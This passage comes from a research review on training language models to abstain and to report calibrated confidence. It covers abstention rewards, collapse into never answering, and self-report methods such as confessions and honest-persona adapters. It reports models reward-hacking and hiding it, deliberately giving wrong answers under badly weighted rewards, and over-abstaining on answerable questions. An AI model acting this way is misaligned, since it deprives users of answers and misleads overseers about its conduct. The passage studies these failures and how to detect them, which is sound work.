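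After the trained model answers a new question, the software prompts it to say whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU subjects left out of training, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models gained less. On one set of unfamiliar questions, LLaMA 7B scored lower than it did after ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1).

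The original model was also highly accurate on the questions that the trained model answered. This suggests that which questions the trained model answered depended on what the network already encoded, although the result would be the same if those questions were easy for every model. The method still trains the model on correct answers it doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues later found that this can overwrite facts the model does know.

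Other versions train the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each factual question and made "I don't know" the training target if all 256 were wrong. The original model had solved 83.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems. After training, it solved 2.4 per cent and abstained on 91.3 per cent.

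This looks like a cautious character being cautious in a subject where it had no reason to be. But some of the abstentions may have been on problems that the trained model could no longer solve. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no abstentions, cut the maths score to 16.3 per cent, perhaps because the model learned to answer without writing out its working.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

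Reinforcement learning can remove the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = (1 + c)p − c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

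With c = 1, the model should answer when p is above 0.5, and with c = 3, when p is above 0.75. In the library example, the network's best guess, 1908, has a probability of 0.5. With c = 3, answering 1908 scores 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain.

Wei and colleagues used c = 1. Their method samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above average if every attempted answer is wrong, and below average if most are right. Whether training favors abstaining therefore depends on how well the model does on that question, so the developers don't need to label in advance what it knows.

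The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The training questions came from only one of the four.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right answers as examples | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| "I don't know" where the model failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
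| +1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half but also removed about one right answer in a hundred. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell further, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent.

Training with the three-way reward also transferred to maths much better than training with "I don't know" labels. The model abstained on 2.7 per cent of the school problems and solved 84.6 per cent, slightly more than before training. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels for what the model did not know before training, the three-way reward worked slightly less well. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed, which is also a problem when training a model on a record of its own behaviour.

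Changing the reward for abstaining, r, moves the point at which answering pays. With +1 for right and −1 for wrong, it pays when 2p − 1 > r, or

p > (1 + r) / 2

Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for r should therefore produce thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. When Llama had documents to consult, it abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 per cent of the training benchmark's test questions, respectively, which matches the predicted order. A developer can make a model more cautious this way, but its level of caution is fixed once training ends.

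### Collapsing into permanent caution

A three-way reward can also teach a model never to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward for a safe fallback. In a maze with a difficult exit and an easily reached safe square, the program headed for the safe square every time at every fallback reward of 0.3 or more. A small Qwen model trained on maths with a fallback reward of 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem.

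The collapse happens because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. A model that abstains 99.9 per cent of the time almost never samples a right answer that could earn a higher reward, so the pressure to answer questions weakens as the model gets closer to always abstaining.

Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising

(1 − a) × log P(success) + a × log(1 − P(error))

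where a sets the degree of caution. A logarithm falls steeply as its argument approaches zero, so a rare success has a large influence on training. They trained Qwen3-4B with several values of a, each paired with an instruction that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, compared with the most optimistic one. The share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

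The caution carried over to AbstentionBench, a set of questions in subjects such as history and medicine that often lack a definite answer. A score that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. This is weak evidence that the model consults its own knowledge, because people can often recognise a question with no definite answer without knowing what a particular model knows.

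The model's written reasoning is also ambiguous. Before abstaining on one problem, the model wrote that it wasn't confident of solving it manually in the time allowed. It may have learned this wording from people, who might well give the same reason in an exam, so the low error rate is better evidence than the explanation.

### Following a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to guess. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models act on such a rule. The prompt set a threshold t and gave t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so answering raised the expected score only when the probability of being right was greater than t.

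The main set consisted of twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

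They also abstained on many questions they could have answered. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got 32 per cent of those 483 right, or about 150. Counting only abstentions would have hidden these missed answers and made the model look careful.

A model can ignore the threshold for reasons other than misjudging how likely it is to be right. Moon showed the models one of their own answers and stated the probability that it was right, but their choice between giving it and abstaining still depended very little on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold in this test but hardly adjusted to it when they had to judge their own answers without help.

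He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace an earlier failure to train this skill to a step in the training method. Many methods subtract the average reward of a group of responses and then divide by the spread:

adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, if a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so abstentions get an adjusted reward of +1 and wrong answers get −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty, which was the only difference between a threshold of 0.5 and one of 0.9.

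He and colleagues left out the division. High thresholds then produced penalties large enough to destabilise training, so they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B went from abstaining on about 19 per cent of questions to about 49 per cent across eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model had learned to use the threshold in the prompt, though its accuracy still fell short of the 90 per cent requested.

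The method did less well on obscure facts than on maths. He and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the company Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers. They used a score that averages over several thresholds and gives zero to a model that never answers. The model scored −0.198 after training for accuracy alone and −0.015 after training with their method. The improvement came mostly from fewer bad guesses, since the model could name only about a fifth of the answers after either kind of training.

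Leading models had the same difficulty when Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025. On its scale from −100 to 100, only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Those models are several generations old, but they show that a model can know a lot and still lose as many points by guessing as it gains.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

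A model can instead give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. The user then decides whether that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a reward based on the Brier score. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

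p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

From the last form, the reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. On average, claiming 90 per cent confidence earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, and claiming 30 per cent earns 0.09. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the library example, "1908, 50 per cent" earns 0.25 on average and "1911, 30 per cent" earns 0.09.

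Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the relevant passages. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
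| HotpotQA: reward for accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests: reward for accuracy | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests: reward for accuracy and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ranking column is more useful for judging self-knowledge, because a character that always claimed 62 per cent confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The trained model could distinguish them, nearly as well on unfamiliar tests as on familiar ones. Its confidence on the unfamiliar tests was still off by 21 points on average, so it had learned more about ranking its answers by reliability than about how confident to be in each.

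*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) takes the model's answer as given and rewards only the confidence, q, stated afterwards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe this reward as a logarithmic score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with limits on extreme values. *Rewarding Doubt* explains that the expected reward is again highest when stated confidence equals the probability of being right. Because the answer is fixed, the model can't improve its confidence score by answering badly, but the confidence training doesn't improve the answers either.

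Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and the methods performed similarly. On maths, Damani and colleagues' reward had the lower calibration error, 14.5 points against 16.9. On other subjects, *Rewarding Doubt* had the lower error, 24.0 against 31.2, and the ranking scores were almost equal.

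### Rewards that favour deliberate mistakes

A small change to the reward can teach a model to hide what it knows. If the reward were only −(q − y)², a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward on several sets of questions, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Rewarding right answers as well prevents this only if the calibration term isn't too heavy. With a weight w on that term, an honestly stated confidence earns

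p − w × p(1 − p)

With w = 1 this is p², which is never negative. With w = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence. On the hardest modified HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 20.3 per cent with a weight of 1 and 9.6 per cent with a weight of 2, a loss of about half its right answers. On the easiest questions, its accuracy fell from 63.2 to 53.0 per cent, a loss of only about a sixth. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of zero.

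Such a model looks humble and well calibrated. Its low confidence is accurate because it ensures that its answer will be wrong. Evaluators would notice the problem only if they compared its accuracy with that of a differently trained model or asked it to answer anyway.

### Confidence levels a model never tries

A correct formula may also fail because of the model's habits before training. Wang and colleagues asked three models for answers and confidence levels on maths problems, and fewer than 5 per cent of the responses had confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. As with the models that always abstained, training had little to work with. If πᵢ is the probability that the model states confidence level i, then

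push towards level i = πᵢ × (expected reward for level i − average expected reward)

If a model gives its confidence as "20 per cent" only once in a thousand answers, training makes it only very slightly more likely to do so, even when that is the right figure. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mainly moved its confidence among a few common values. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

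To widen the range, they first fine-tuned the model on its own answers with new confidence levels attached. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set

target confidence = ½ × (share of the 50 that were right) + ½ × (1 if this answer was right, 0 if it was wrong)

They used the same number of examples of each target and trained the model on its reasoning only when the answer was correct, so that it could learn to report low confidence in its mistakes without learning to repeat them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, calibration error was 8.6 points on maths instead of 14.5, and 18.2 on other subjects instead of 31.2.

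Outside maths, the fine-tuning stage alone nearly halved the original model's calibration error, from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but lowered its ranking score from 65.7 to 61.2. The model's confidence fell to a more realistic level but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect from a more modest character. The ranking score improved only after reinforcement learning, when it reached 71.3.

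### Choosing answers without retraining

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and have other software decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Their selector is a separately trained add-on that estimates whether a proposed answer to a question is right. They trained it on 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's own answers, each marked right or wrong.

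On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9 per cent of questions, and 14.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's judgement of its answers, let through answers to 20.2 per cent of questions, and 23.0 per cent of those answers were wrong. Terven and colleagues also tested changes to reinforcement learning, but none produced a reliable gain. Training the selector three times took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took nearly 24 hours.

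This doesn't show that selection is better in general. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 in He and colleagues' training. Terven and colleagues also used small rewards for high thresholds from the start, which amounts to fixing b at 1. When He and colleagues did the same, their model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

Selection can also fail on unfamiliar questions. On questions from web searches, the selector's choices still scored slightly worse than showing no answers. Moon found a similar problem with a filter that used a model's own probability that its answer was right. He adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the filter to PopQA, where it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

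A filter also doesn't change the character, so the Assistant still writes "1908" without hedging, and the user is protected only if the software withholds the reply. This may be enough for a single fact, but in an answer with twenty facts, a model that can express doubt about one of them is more useful than software that shows or hides the whole reply.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

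Researchers often test these methods on subjects left out of the training, but a model could pass by learning which questions are hard in general. For example, it could learn from enough text that people rarely know the birthdays of minor researchers. A stricter test is to train the model on labels for which questions a different model can answer. If it then chooses which questions to answer as well as it does when trained on its own labels, its choices probably depend on what is hard for models in general.

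Moon ran this test on OLMo 3 7B. He trained the model to answer or abstain according to estimates of its own chance of being right, and trained a control on estimates made for a different model. The model trained on its own estimates was no better than the control at choosing when to answer, and Moon concludes that it had learned "a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge". Qwen2.5-7B did gain a small advantage from its own estimates, but only one training run was done. The OLMo result resembles Blandfort and Pawar's finding that self-reports describe AI assistants in general, but it concerns individual facts, for which networks do have internal signals.

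OLMo's learned abstention was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered about 1 per cent of questions, but when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered more than 93 per cent. The network's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the training had tied abstention largely to the form of the prompt. Researchers can therefore detect a learned manner of answering by changing only the wording of a prompt, without access to the network's internal activity.

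None of the reward experiments above included the swapped labels, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on self-knowledge. Another useful test would be to teach a trained model new facts through ordinary text prediction. Suppose the model abstains on the library question, and developers then train it on local newspapers that give the date. If its abstention depends on its own signal, it should begin to answer. If it has learned to be careful about small-town libraries, it should keep abstaining even though the network now encodes the date.

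Che and Li found that setting Gemma's unknown-name feature to a natural value hardly changed how often the model abstained. Researchers could repeat the experiment before and after training with a three-way reward to see whether the training gives that feature, or the broader direction Che and Li tested, more influence over the reply.

### Reports trained separately from the answer

The methods described so far reward a single reply, which has to both please the user and be honest about its limits. Several newer methods add a separate report. In OpenAI's confessions method, published in 2025, a model finishes its answer and then writes a second text listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it followed them. A judging model rewards this text only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut.

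OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases. The method works best for violations that the model can recognise. If a model gives a wrong birthday because the network treats it as correct, there is no violation that it can recognise and report. A confession may also depend on the transcript rather than on any inner signal, since a careful outsider who reads that a program deleted the failing tests can report it just as well. Giving the same transcripts to a different model with the same training would measure how much the confessing model adds to what the transcript already shows.

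*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second, honest persona to review the main model's answers. The developers store this persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on only after the main model has answered. The persona runs on the same network and can draw on the internal activity left over from writing the answer, which an outside reader can't see.

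The developers tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and conceal doing so. The honest persona identified the behaviour with up to 96 per cent accuracy. It could also describe invented biases of the reward system that the model had learned about in training. Those descriptions are the stronger evidence because a persona that had only learned to be suspicious could have accused the model of something, but couldn't have supplied correct details that weren't in the conversation. Changing the speaker also tests whether a model is withholding knowledge.

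Introspection adapters, another method from 2026, build a similar comparison into the training. Researchers fine-tune many copies of one model, each to have a different known behaviour. They then train a single adapter that leads every copy to describe its own behaviour, and test it on copies that weren't used to train it. The adapter and the question are the same each time, so a correct description of a new behaviour has to come from the differences between the copies' weights and can't come from a more candid character alone. The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained by different methods to hide what they had learned.

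Fine-tuning for a single purpose may leave a clearer trace than ordinary training, so it may be easier for a model to report that it promotes a certain product than to estimate how often it gives way to users in philosophy. Blandfort and Pawar's discrimination test would be a good next step for these adapters, because the models differ widely on it and nobody implanted the differences. If an adapter trained on implanted behaviours could also predict the rates in this test better than the same model's answers about AI agents in general, it would be detecting something about the particular network that the model's ordinary self-reports leave out.
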